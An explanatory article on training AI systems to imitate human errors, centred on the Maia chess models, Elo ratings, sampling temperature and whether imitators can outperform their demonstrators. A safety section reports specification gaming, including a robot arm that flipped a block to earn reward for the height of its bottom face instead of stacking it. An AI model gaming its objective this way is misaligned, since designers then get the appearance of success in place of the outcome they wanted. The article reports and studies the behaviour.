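# Imitating Human Errors Instead of Optimizing for the Best Answer

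## The idea of copying human errors and the terms it uses

Most AI systems that make decisions pick the option with the highest score. Some researchers instead train systems to pick the option that a person of a given skill would pick, even when it is a bad one. The clearest examples come from chess, where Maia, an engine from the University of Toronto, Microsoft Research and Cornell University, plays the moves that human players of a chosen strength tend to play. Outside chess, behavioural cloning trains robots and other software on recorded human actions, and quantilizers, a design from AI safety research, choose at random from the better actions that people might take. Researchers are interested partly because human-like programs make good opponents and could make good teachers, and partly for safety, on the theory that a machine with human failings will not push a badly chosen goal to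 a harmful extreme.

### One position, three ways to choose

*Introducing Maia* (2020), Maia Chess's announcement of its engine, includes a position from a human game in which White is well ahead and has a pawn on b5. White can capture with it on a6 (written bxa6) or push it to b6. The human player pushed the pawn, a tempting move because it attacks Black's queen, but the queen can then capture on c5, which erases most of White's advantage. Capturing on a6 would have forced open the queenside and won the game.

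We can compare how three programs would play White here, starting with a full-strength engine. Stockfish, which many rank as the strongest of these engines, searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. It repeats the search one half-move deeper each time, skipping most of the branches that look poor. An engine like this captures on a6 every time.

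Now suppose the engine is weakened so that on one move in ten it ignores its search and plays a random legal move. If White has 30 legal moves, the engine still captures on a6 about 90% of the time. It plays the tempting push to b6 once in 300 tries on average, no more often than any pointless rook move.

The last program is a model of players rated 1500, trained on records of their moves. The Maia versions for players rated 1100 to 1400 predict the push to b6, and the versions for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture. The 1500 model therefore chooses the same move as the full-strength engine, but it does so because players at that level have mostly stopped falling for b6. Copying human error means making the mistakes that the people being modeled make, while also getting right what they get right.

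All three programs follow a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The full-strength engine's policy puts practically all the probability on one move. The dice-throwing version spreads a tenth of that probability evenly over all legal moves. The model of 1500-rated players assigns each move a probability according to how often such players would choose it, so a bad move gets almost no probability unless it attracts these players.

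A model's *demonstrators* are the people whose recorded choices it learns to copy. Their *error profile* is which mistakes they make, in which situations, and how often. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) cites large analyses of online games that relate human error to the player's skill, the difficulty of the position and the time available for the move. The same person can therefore have quite different profiles with ten minutes on the clock and with ten seconds. *Skill-matched imitation* means training a model to choose as people of a stated skill level do, with the aim of reproducing their whole error profile.

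### What a rating measures

The 1500 in these examples is an *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player who leads by D points, the usual formula is:

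expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, which matches the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Some players on Lichess, the free chess site whose games trained Maia, are 2,600 points apart, or 13 times the 200-point lead, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later version of the engine.

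Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. The mean rating on Lichess, which uses a descendant of Elo's system, was 1525 in 2020, so a 1500-rated player there was about average. According to the Stockfish documentation, a top engine is close to impossible to place on the human scale, because a person would first have to get a few wins and draws against it.

A rating also doesn't show how a player got their results. Two players who each go wrong in 20 positions out of 100 might make all the same mistakes or have none in common. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), the paper that introduced Maia, makes the general point that a person and an AI with similar accuracy on a task may still make very different decisions. Even if the dice-throwing engine were adjusted to score exactly like a 1500-rated player, its error profile would not match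 any real player's.

### Random weakening and human-like error

Chess sites have for years weakened engines to give ordinary players a chance of winning, mostly by limiting how many moves ahead the program searches. To test how closely such engines match human play, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and measured how often each one picked the move that a human had actually played. The versions did so between 33% and 41% of the time, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. The depth-15 version, for instance, matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version predicted moves best, although it plays much better than they do.

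Those engines searched only a few moves ahead and made no random choices, so the experiment does not directly test random blunders. But Maia Chess describes the result as resembling ordinary Stockfish play with a lot of noise mixed in. Similarly, Blass reported on a computer-chess forum, in *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, that a weakened Stockfish on Lichess played many apparently random moves against a beginner and once missed a checkmate in one. This is a single anecdote, but it shows what people find odd about such opponents, which can defend a hard position well and then overlook something that few people would.

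Better evidence comes from the mistakes people make. Maia Chess reports that even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for free, Maia predicts the exact move about a quarter of the time. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. If human play were a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players only blundering more often, no model could predict which blunder a person would make, and there would be no such thing as an 1100-rated style.

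Tang and colleagues observe that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, and that the same player will not always make the same decision in the same position. Human error has a good deal of structure but also some randomness, so an error profile has to include how often each mistake occurs as well as what the mistakes are.

### Why anyone would give up the best answer

The oldest reason for imitating human errors is to give people better opponents. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that once engines had overtaken every human player, games against them became less fun and less instructive. Video-game designers had the same problem with computer-controlled enemies that aimed perfectly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, repeat one designer's advice that such an enemy should miss with its first shot, so that the player learns where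 the attack is coming from without getting hurt. Skill-matched imitation takes its mistakes from demonstrators instead of having a designer invent them for their effect, in the hope that the system will feel like a person throughout a game and not only at scripted moments.

A learner can easily see that an engine's move was better than their own, but Tang and colleagues argue that it is hard to see how the learner could realistically have found it. The best move can even be bad advice. Microsoft's project page, *Maia*, warns that an advanced move may be dangerous for a novice, who may not understand the resulting position. A model of players at the learner's level helps because it separates typical mistakes from bad luck. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, suggests that players use it to identify their predictable mistakes and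 decide what to work on. The push to b6 would be a good exercise for someone rated 1300 but mostly a waste of time for someone rated 1700.

Another aim is prediction for its own sake. Chess programmers ordinarily try to find the move a player should make, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg try to predict the move a human at a given skill level will make, so a correct prediction can be a bad move. Forecasting human errors would be useful well beyond chess, and they mention medicine, law, hiring and lending as fields in which researchers have begun to ask similar questions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) list several uses for a good move predictor within chess, including human-like play, natural mistakes, tutoring and the paths that players follow as they improve.

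People would want realistic partners, patient teachers and accurate forecasts even if every optimizing machine were harmless. Safety is the only reason for copying human errors that depends on the best answer being dangerous, and explaining it requires some ideas that chess does not illustrate.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

The designers of a chess engine want it to achieve checkmate, which the rules of chess define. Most tasks have no such definition of success, so designers use a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that imperfectly represents what they want. For example, a basketball coach who picked players by height alone would be using height as a proxy for ability. Taller players do tend to be better, but a team chosen this way will be worse than the general trend suggests, because the coach has selected for height and ability only partly follows it.

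*Goodhart's law* describes this kind of failure, in which a measure stops tracking its target when someone optimizes it hard. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in data tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, includes the basketball example and describes four mechanisms behind the law. The coach's proxy fails simply because it correlates imperfectly with the target. A proxy can also fail because its link to the target was never causal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain, or because another agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

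The remaining mechanism, which they call extremal, matters most for the idea of copying people. Suppose a score tracks the goal well across all the ordinary options. A weak optimizer chooses among those options and gets good results. A strong optimizer searches more widely for the highest score and can end up choosing a very unusual option, where nobody has checked that the score still tracks the goal. Demski and Garrabrant find this especially worrying because there may be little or no warning. The score can work well at every level of optimization that anyone has tried and fail at the next.

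Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for when a system satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is fairly difficult, so the system learned to flip the red block upside down instead, which also raised the bottom face. The learning algorithm worked properly. Krakovna and colleagues add that a poorer algorithm might miss such a loophole and end up closer to what the designers intended.

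That remark contains the basic idea of the safety argument. People asked to stack a red block on a blue one will usually do it. Some will drop the red block, but hardly anyone will flip it over and call the job finished. A model trained on recordings of their movements would also drop blocks sometimes, which is a nuisance, but it would probably flip them very rarely, since no score rewards it for doing so.

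In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed making a general AI system safer by using two measures to limit it to roughly human ability. The first, capping memory and computing power, weakens a system much as a depth limit weakens Stockfish, but does not guarantee that its remaining errors will be human ones. The second, replicating some human cognitive biases, is closer to skill-matched imitation. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research plan from an AI safety company, aims for systems whose behaviour people can predict and bound. It proposes that, when in doubt, these systems should fall back on "human-like failure modes". Arbital's *Against mimicry* grants that a machine that copies you will not plot to take over the world unless you would do so in its place, but objects that most realistic systems cannot copy a person exactly in any rich domain.

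The claim is that a system that imitates the choices of people at a stated skill level, including their mistakes, will seldom take the extreme and harmful actions that score best on a proxy objective, because people seldom take them. Such a system is also claimed to be safer than one that is merely weaker or noisier, because people already know how to expect and survive the errors it will make. Whether imitating human errors actually protects people is an open question.

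## How chess models learn and are tested on human errors

Copying human errors can make a system safer only if the system copies them accurately, and researchers have tested this accuracy most thoroughly in chess. The chess site Lichess, where people had played more than a billion games by 2020, records every move along with the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. An engine can then calculate how bad each move was.

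### How Maia learns to choose a human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia from the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of who will win. The program then searches further ahead along the promising moves before choosing one. Maia keeps the network but learns from human games and does not search.

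There are nine Maia networks, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players in the same band. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, can go from random moves to superhuman play on the same number of games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest kinds of game. They also dropped every move after either player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds, because people that rushed may move more or less at random.

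In each training step, the network receives a position and the 12 half-moves that led up to it, and gives every possible move a probability. The training program then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the human's choice:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the move the human played)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that move a 50% probability, 1.39 if it gave 25%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the loss slightly smaller. It does this for about 400 million positions.

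This is a simple form of behavioural cloning. The loss for a move does not depend on how good the move was. If a quarter of 1300-rated players fall for a certain trap, the network minimizes its average loss by giving that mistake a probability of a quarter. A network that learned perfectly would therefore give each mistake a probability equal to how often players in that rating band make it in that position.

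Maia predicts the move to which it assigns the highest probability. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added even a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because looking ahead rules out some of the mistakes people make. Removing information about earlier moves lowered its accuracy by about 3 points.

### How often Maia matches people

The standard test is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the human played. For each rating band, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took 10,000 games from December 2019, a month kept out of training. They skipped the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any moves made in time trouble. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

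The Maia networks matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, compared with at most 41% for the weakened versions of Stockfish and 46% for the best of eight versions of Leela. Maia's lowest score, which equaled Leela's highest, came when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

For skill-matched imitation, it matters more that each Maia network predicts moves best for players close to its own rating band, usually one band above it, and gets steadily worse on either side of that peak. We would expect this if the networks had learned how people at a given level play, and not just how to play decent chess. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with skill level, and one version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

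The 1100 and 1900 networks still have the same top choice in 65% of positions, and networks at neighbouring levels agree in up to 79%. Many chess moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious to nearly everyone. Most of the difference between weak and strong players' errors must lie in the other third of positions or in the moves the networks rank below their top choice.

### Predicting when people will blunder

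Bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, but Maia predicts human moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including large mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also set a separate task of predicting whether a player is about to make a large mistake, regardless of which one.

The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated these chances from how often Lichess players had won from positions with a given Stockfish score. They then trained new networks on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and tested them on equal numbers of each, so that guessing would be right half the time. Their best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's score for the position. Random forests,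 a simpler statistical method, were right 56.4% and 63.0% of the time, respectively.

These figures would be less useful in a real game, where blunders are much rarer than one move in two. If people blunder on one move in ten and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and non-blunders, it would predict about 33 blunders in 100 moves, and only about 7 of those would be real.

Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that many people had reached, the best network predicted whether more than 10% of them had blundered with 76.9% accuracy. The researchers suggest that grouping the decisions averages out some of the noise. However, these positions come almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games, so the result may not hold for the middle.

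McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried using the original Maia networks to predict blunders. They report that the specialized networks did far better, but give no figures. This was an early sign that a model can be good at matching human moves and still be poor at predicting when people will blunder.

### One model for every rating

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically from one rating level to the next. One network might predict that players will handle a position correctly, the next that they will make a terrible mistake, and the one after that they will handle it correctly again. Tang and colleagues point out that people do not improve this way. Their Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

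Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. The two players' embeddings influence the network's attention layers, which determine how much weight each feature of the board gets. The model can thus predict different moves for the same position depending on the players' ratings. Changing a player's own rating altered up to 22% of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6%. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining human-like models with search, describes a similar network for Go that takes into account the player's strength and the era in which they played.

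To measure how smoothly the predictions change, Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. This was true of 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. They chose not to force the figure higher, because real players may differ in ways that don't follow a smooth path. Maia-2 was also somewhat more accurate, matching 53.25% of moves on Maia's own test positions, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network.

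Because Maia-2 uses one network for all ratings, researchers can study what changes inside it at lower ratings. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating. Even when Maia-2 was choosing moves like a beginner, its internal activity still contained information about threats that a human beginner might not notice.

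Next, they retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 could already solve all of these positions at a high rating, so we should not expect as large an improvement in chess generally. But the result does show that Maia-2 can copy a beginner's choices without copying the ignorance that probably causes many of them, since a fairly small change to the network was enough to recover its stronger play.

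### Adding earlier moves and the clock

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in May 2026, represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how squares relate to one another through the ways that pieces move. Its input also includes the seven previous positions. Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 and earlier models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The earlier models included Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves much as a language model treats text, and GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

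| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2 scores 52.0% here and 53.25% on Maia's test positions, so a difference of a percentage point or two between models means little unless both were tested on the same positions.

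Monroe and colleagues found that larger models mainly improve predictions for strong players. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. They attribute this to weaker players making simple but inconsistent moves, which leave little for a better model to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes a more sophisticated model. Including earlier positions helps most with weaker players, perhaps because those positions reveal something about the individual player. In a small version of Maia-3, including them raised overall accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions instead of seven brought no further improvement.

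*Otter* (Kumar S, August 2026) reported a much larger benefit. Its 15.3-million-parameter model, also called Otter, takes in the last 20 moves and the time on the clock. Kumar S tested three versions on the same 1.1 million positions from rapid games, 100,000 from each of 11 rating bands. With only the board and the ratings, the model matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.23%. The clock improved the match rate by at least two percentage points in every band.

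Kumar S concludes that ignoring earlier moves is the main thing holding back models like Maia-2. This may be an overstatement, since earlier positions improved Otter by 5.2 points but the small Maia-3 by only 1.4. One likely reason for the difference is that Otter's test includes the first few moves of each game, where the full model beat the board-only version by 12.6 points, while the Maia-3 test leaves them out. Otter's board-only version may also just be weak. Kumar S compares Otter's 55.23% with the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues published for Maia-2, but the models were tested on different positions, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

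### What move-matching accuracy leaves out

If 100 players rated 1500 had White in the earlier position, 60 might capture on a6, 25 might make the tempting push to b6 and 15 might move a rook. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% describes the players perfectly. A second model might give the capture 98% and the other two moves 1% each. Both models have a move-matching accuracy of 60%, because accuracy depends only on a model's most likely move, which is the capture in both cases. But if each model played the position 100 times by drawing moves from its probabilities, the first would push the pawn about 25 times and the second about once.

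A measure called perplexity can distinguish the two models in the example. It is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four moves, one of which the human then played, would have a perplexity of 4. The first model's perplexity is about 2.6 and the second's is about 6.4. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the original Maia networks. Maia-2 also tended to give a higher probability to the moves people had played, and the difference was greatest for errors and blunders. This is better evidence than accuracy that it had learned something about mistakes. But perplexity is based on an average over all moves, most of which are not blunders, so a model could score well while making blunders too rarely.

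*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced Allie, argues that a human-like program should choose moves as a person would, take about as long over them, and resign when a person would. Allie resigned in only 0.1% of the positions where the human had played on.

Kumar S writes that Otter, like all earlier models of human chess, systematically underpredicts blunders. When a player makes a major error, Otter usually predicts a more sensible move. Kumar S gives no figure for this, but attributes it to blunders being rare and therefore having little weight in training.

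At least part of this has a simpler explanation. In the example above, even the perfect model never ranks the push to b6 first, because most players don't make that mistake. If blunders are mostly minority choices, any model will seem to underpredict them when we look only at its most likely move. To find out whether a model really blunders too rarely, we have to draw moves from its probabilities and count the blunders.

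### Whether models blunder as often as people

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* reports such a count. The researchers trained two versions of a 23-million-parameter model, closely based on Maia-3, on the same games, but gave only one version access to the clock. They sampled moves from each model at a temperature of 1, which leaves its learned probabilities unchanged, and evaluated the moves with Stockfish.

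The researchers measured how bad each move was in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5% left (nine seconds in a three-minute game). The model given clock information stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout. The model without it learned a kind of compromise between relaxed and hurried play, so its moves were slightly worse than people's when there was plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns better when there was almost none.

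The blunder rates show the same thing. In positions where the player had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock as an input blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The researchers then changed the first model's clock input to show plenty of time in these same positions, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The boards had not changed, so the clock input must have caused the drop.

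Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this. The model with the clock was ahead by only 0.73 percentage points over all positions and 2.45 points in severe time trouble, even though the model without it made nearly a fifth fewer blunders than people do in severe time trouble.

This is a problem especially for the Maia models, because their training leaves out the moves that people make with little time left. The researchers also trained a larger model that uses the clock and compared it with Maia-3 on the same positions. Under Maia-3's rules for which positions to include, the new model matched 57.88% of players' moves and Maia-3 matched 57.46%. In severe time trouble, the gap was almost five percentage points. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it does not show how often Maia-3 blunders.

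The close match between 11.6% and 11.4% is the best evidence so far that a model can make mistakes as often as people do. But a model could have the right overall rate and still blunder in the wrong positions. The figures also combine players rated from 1200 to 2500, so the model might be too strong at one level and too weak at another. They come from a single training run of each version, although the researchers repeated the accuracy comparison with three shorter runs and got similar results.

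### Models of individual players

Players with the same rating can differ enough for a program to tell them apart. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes a network that identifies players from their moves. It correctly identified 86% of 578 players from a pool of 2,844 candidates, compared with about 0.04% for random guessing. It also worked when all the candidates had similar ratings, identifying 92.5% of 522 players in the 1900 band and all 19 players in the 1100 band. A model of 1500-rated players in general will not capture these differences.

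The obvious way to model one player is to train a model like Maia further on that player's games. According to *Matilda*, researchers who did this in 2022 improved move-matching accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

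Maia4All needs only about 20 games to adapt to a new player. It starts from Maia-2 and first learns a separate embedding for each of many very active players, spread evenly over the rating bands. For a new player, another network identifies which of these players the newcomer most resembles and combines their embeddings into a starting point. Training then adjusts only the new embedding, so there is much less to learn from the 20 games. Across players from all the rating bands, this raised accuracy from about 51.4% to 53.2%. Adjusting Maia-2's embeddings without first learning from the active players reached only 51.9%.

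The network that finds similar players can also identify individual players from their games. Given about 20 games, it picked the right person out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. It had trained on other games by these candidates, so the test doesn't show whether it can identify players it hasn't seen before.

A player can have a distinctive style without making distinctive mistakes. They might be easy to recognize because they like certain sound openings or always trade queens early. So a program that can tell two players apart, or predict slightly more of their moves, has not necessarily learned which blunders each tends to make.

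Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette show how much the choice of test can matter in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). They adapted Maia-2 to 16 elite players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and tested it with and without a limited search. Besides accuracy, they measured how far the overall pattern of a model's moves differed from the player's. They reduced each move to a point on a map and compared how many points fell in each of the map's 225 squares. A score of 0 means the patterns are identical. Two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average.

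| Model | Moves matched | Difference from the player's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The model with search is the most like the player by the new measure, even though it matches far fewer of the player's moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy is a poor test of style. But they admit that the search and the compression may have smoothed out the differences. A map with only 225 squares can also easily put a good move and a blunder in the same square. They suggest checking the measure against players' blunder rates, which would show more directly whether a model of Fischer makes the mistakes he made.

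Researchers already use models of individual players to simulate games between those players. *Amadeus* (2026) trains one model for each of two players, without using any games they played against each other, and then has the models play. It trains its base model from scratch because the released ones might already have learned from the target players' games. A simulated match depends on both players' error profiles, because each player's mistakes create positions the other must respond to.

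## Why an imitator can play better or worse than the people it copies

An imitator's strength depends on how accurately it has learned people's choices and on how it picks a move from the probabilities it has learned. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it will make mistakes about as often as people do. If it always plays the most likely move, it can be much stronger than the people it learned from, but when that move is a mistake, it will make the mistake every time.

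### Scattered errors and shared errors

Programmers control this choice with a setting called the *temperature*. To choose a move at temperature T, the program raises each move's learned probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a move = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all moves)

A temperature of 1 leaves the program's move probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely moves more likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, the chance that the program plays its top choice approaches 100%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

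Suppose novices find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time and make each of six errors 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly is right 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.01 for each error, so the model is right 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of the time. Near temperature 0, it is almost always right, even though the novices it learned from usually get the position wrong.

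In a second position, 50% of novices fall for the same trap, 40% find the right move, and the other 10% make one of five other errors. At temperature 1, the model again plays the right move 40% of the time. But the most likely move is now the one that falls into the trap, so near temperature 0 the model plays it every time.

| Temperature | Right move, scattered errors | Right move, shared trap |
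|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature removes scattered errors, which vary from person to person or from one attempt to the next. But if more people choose an error than choose the right move, low temperature makes the imitator repeat that error every time. For example, the Maia networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 rank the tempting push to b6 first. Near temperature 0, they would push the pawn every time in that position, though some real players at those levels would surely capture instead.

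An overall score can hide this. On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of position, a model that always plays its top choice would be right 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the novices. It would look like a slightly better novice, even though no novice falls for every trap and gets everything else right.

Lowering the temperature is a convenient way to adjust a program's strength. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) studied a network that imitates human Go players and found that a setting between plain sampling and always playing the top choice was best for reaching the desired strength. A program tuned this way may win as often as the people it copies but make a different mix of mistakes.

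Shared errors also occur in networks that copy machines. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, examined a strong chess network trained to copy the choices of a searching engine. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the solution was its second choice. If the network always plays its top choice, it will fail those puzzles every time. If it instead picked moves at random according to its probabilities, it would sometimes solve them, but it would also sometimes fail puzzles it now solves.

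### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform all of its demonstrators. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot do this when sampling at temperature 1.

The proof assumes that all the demonstrators face the same mix of situations and contribute equally to the data in each. Given unlimited data, a model that minimizes the usual imitation loss learns the average of their policies. Its expected score in any situation is then the average of their expected scores:

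imitator's score = (score of demonstrator 1 + … + score of demonstrator k) / k

A perfect imitator of a group chooses correctly as often as the group's members do on average, so it can't do better than the best of them. If three demonstrators choose correctly 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the imitator chooses correctly 40% of the time, which is better than the worst demonstrator but worse than the best.

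Lowering the temperature can get around this limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing its top option would beat them all. They compare this to a vote among the demonstrators. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first player makes one particular mistake and the second makes a different one. Averaging the two players gives the right move 40% and each mistake 30%, so the right move wins the vote.

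The vote also works for a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random, since the random choices rarely agree. It works for a group of specialists too, if each is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere. It fails in the trap position, where the most popular move is wrong.

The theorem applies to single decisions drawn from a fixed mix of situations. In chess, each move affects which positions come next, so a player's rating isn't simply an average over separate decisions. The theorem is therefore a good guide to what should happen in chess, but not a guarantee.

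### Chess models that outplayed their demonstrators

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models on Lichess games from 2023, one using only players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in plain-text records of the games, with no access to a board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings. Any model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

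Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three weakened versions of Stockfish. At temperature 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore rated roughly 500 points above the best players it had learned from, which gives it an expected score of about 95% against them under the Elo formula. As the theory predicts, the models outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

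To find where the improvement came from, they took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and compared the move it played in each position at temperature 0.001 with moves drawn at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players often play reasonably well until they make one terrible move. A vote removes most of these terrible moves if the players make them in different places.

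The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were too similar. They argue that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes many random mistakes, but a 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. To check this, they measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, and found the most variety among players rated up to 1000 and the least among those rated up to 1500.

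This is plausible but far from proven. The measure covers only positions that many players had reached, mostly openings and endgames, so it leaves out most of the middlegame. It also doesn't separate mistakes from good moves. Players' choices could become less varied because more of them find the best move or because more of them fall for the same trap, and these would have opposite effects on a vote. Alternatively, a fairly small network playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whoever it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help settle this.

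The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because the models played only against engines. Zhang and colleagues had worked out Stockfish's ratings from its games against Maia bots on Lichess, so the link to human players is indirect. Miłosz and colleagues point out that another chess network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 in a tournament against engines. The improvement at low temperature is more certain than the exact figure of 1500, because each model faced the same opponents at every temperature.

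Zhang and colleagues caution that voting removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot. In their examples, at least some demonstrators sometimes choose the right move.

### Demonstrators who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by several of the same researchers, trained language models on the writing of simulated experts. Each expert knew some of a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places and was wrong about the rest.

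In the first experiment, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and made errors independently of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer, because for a typical fact about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

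Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often have the same misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. An imitator can still beat all its demonstrators if people write more of the training data on subjects they know well. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers in the training data and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the cryptography answers, a perfect imitator would be right 78% of the time in both subjects (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%).

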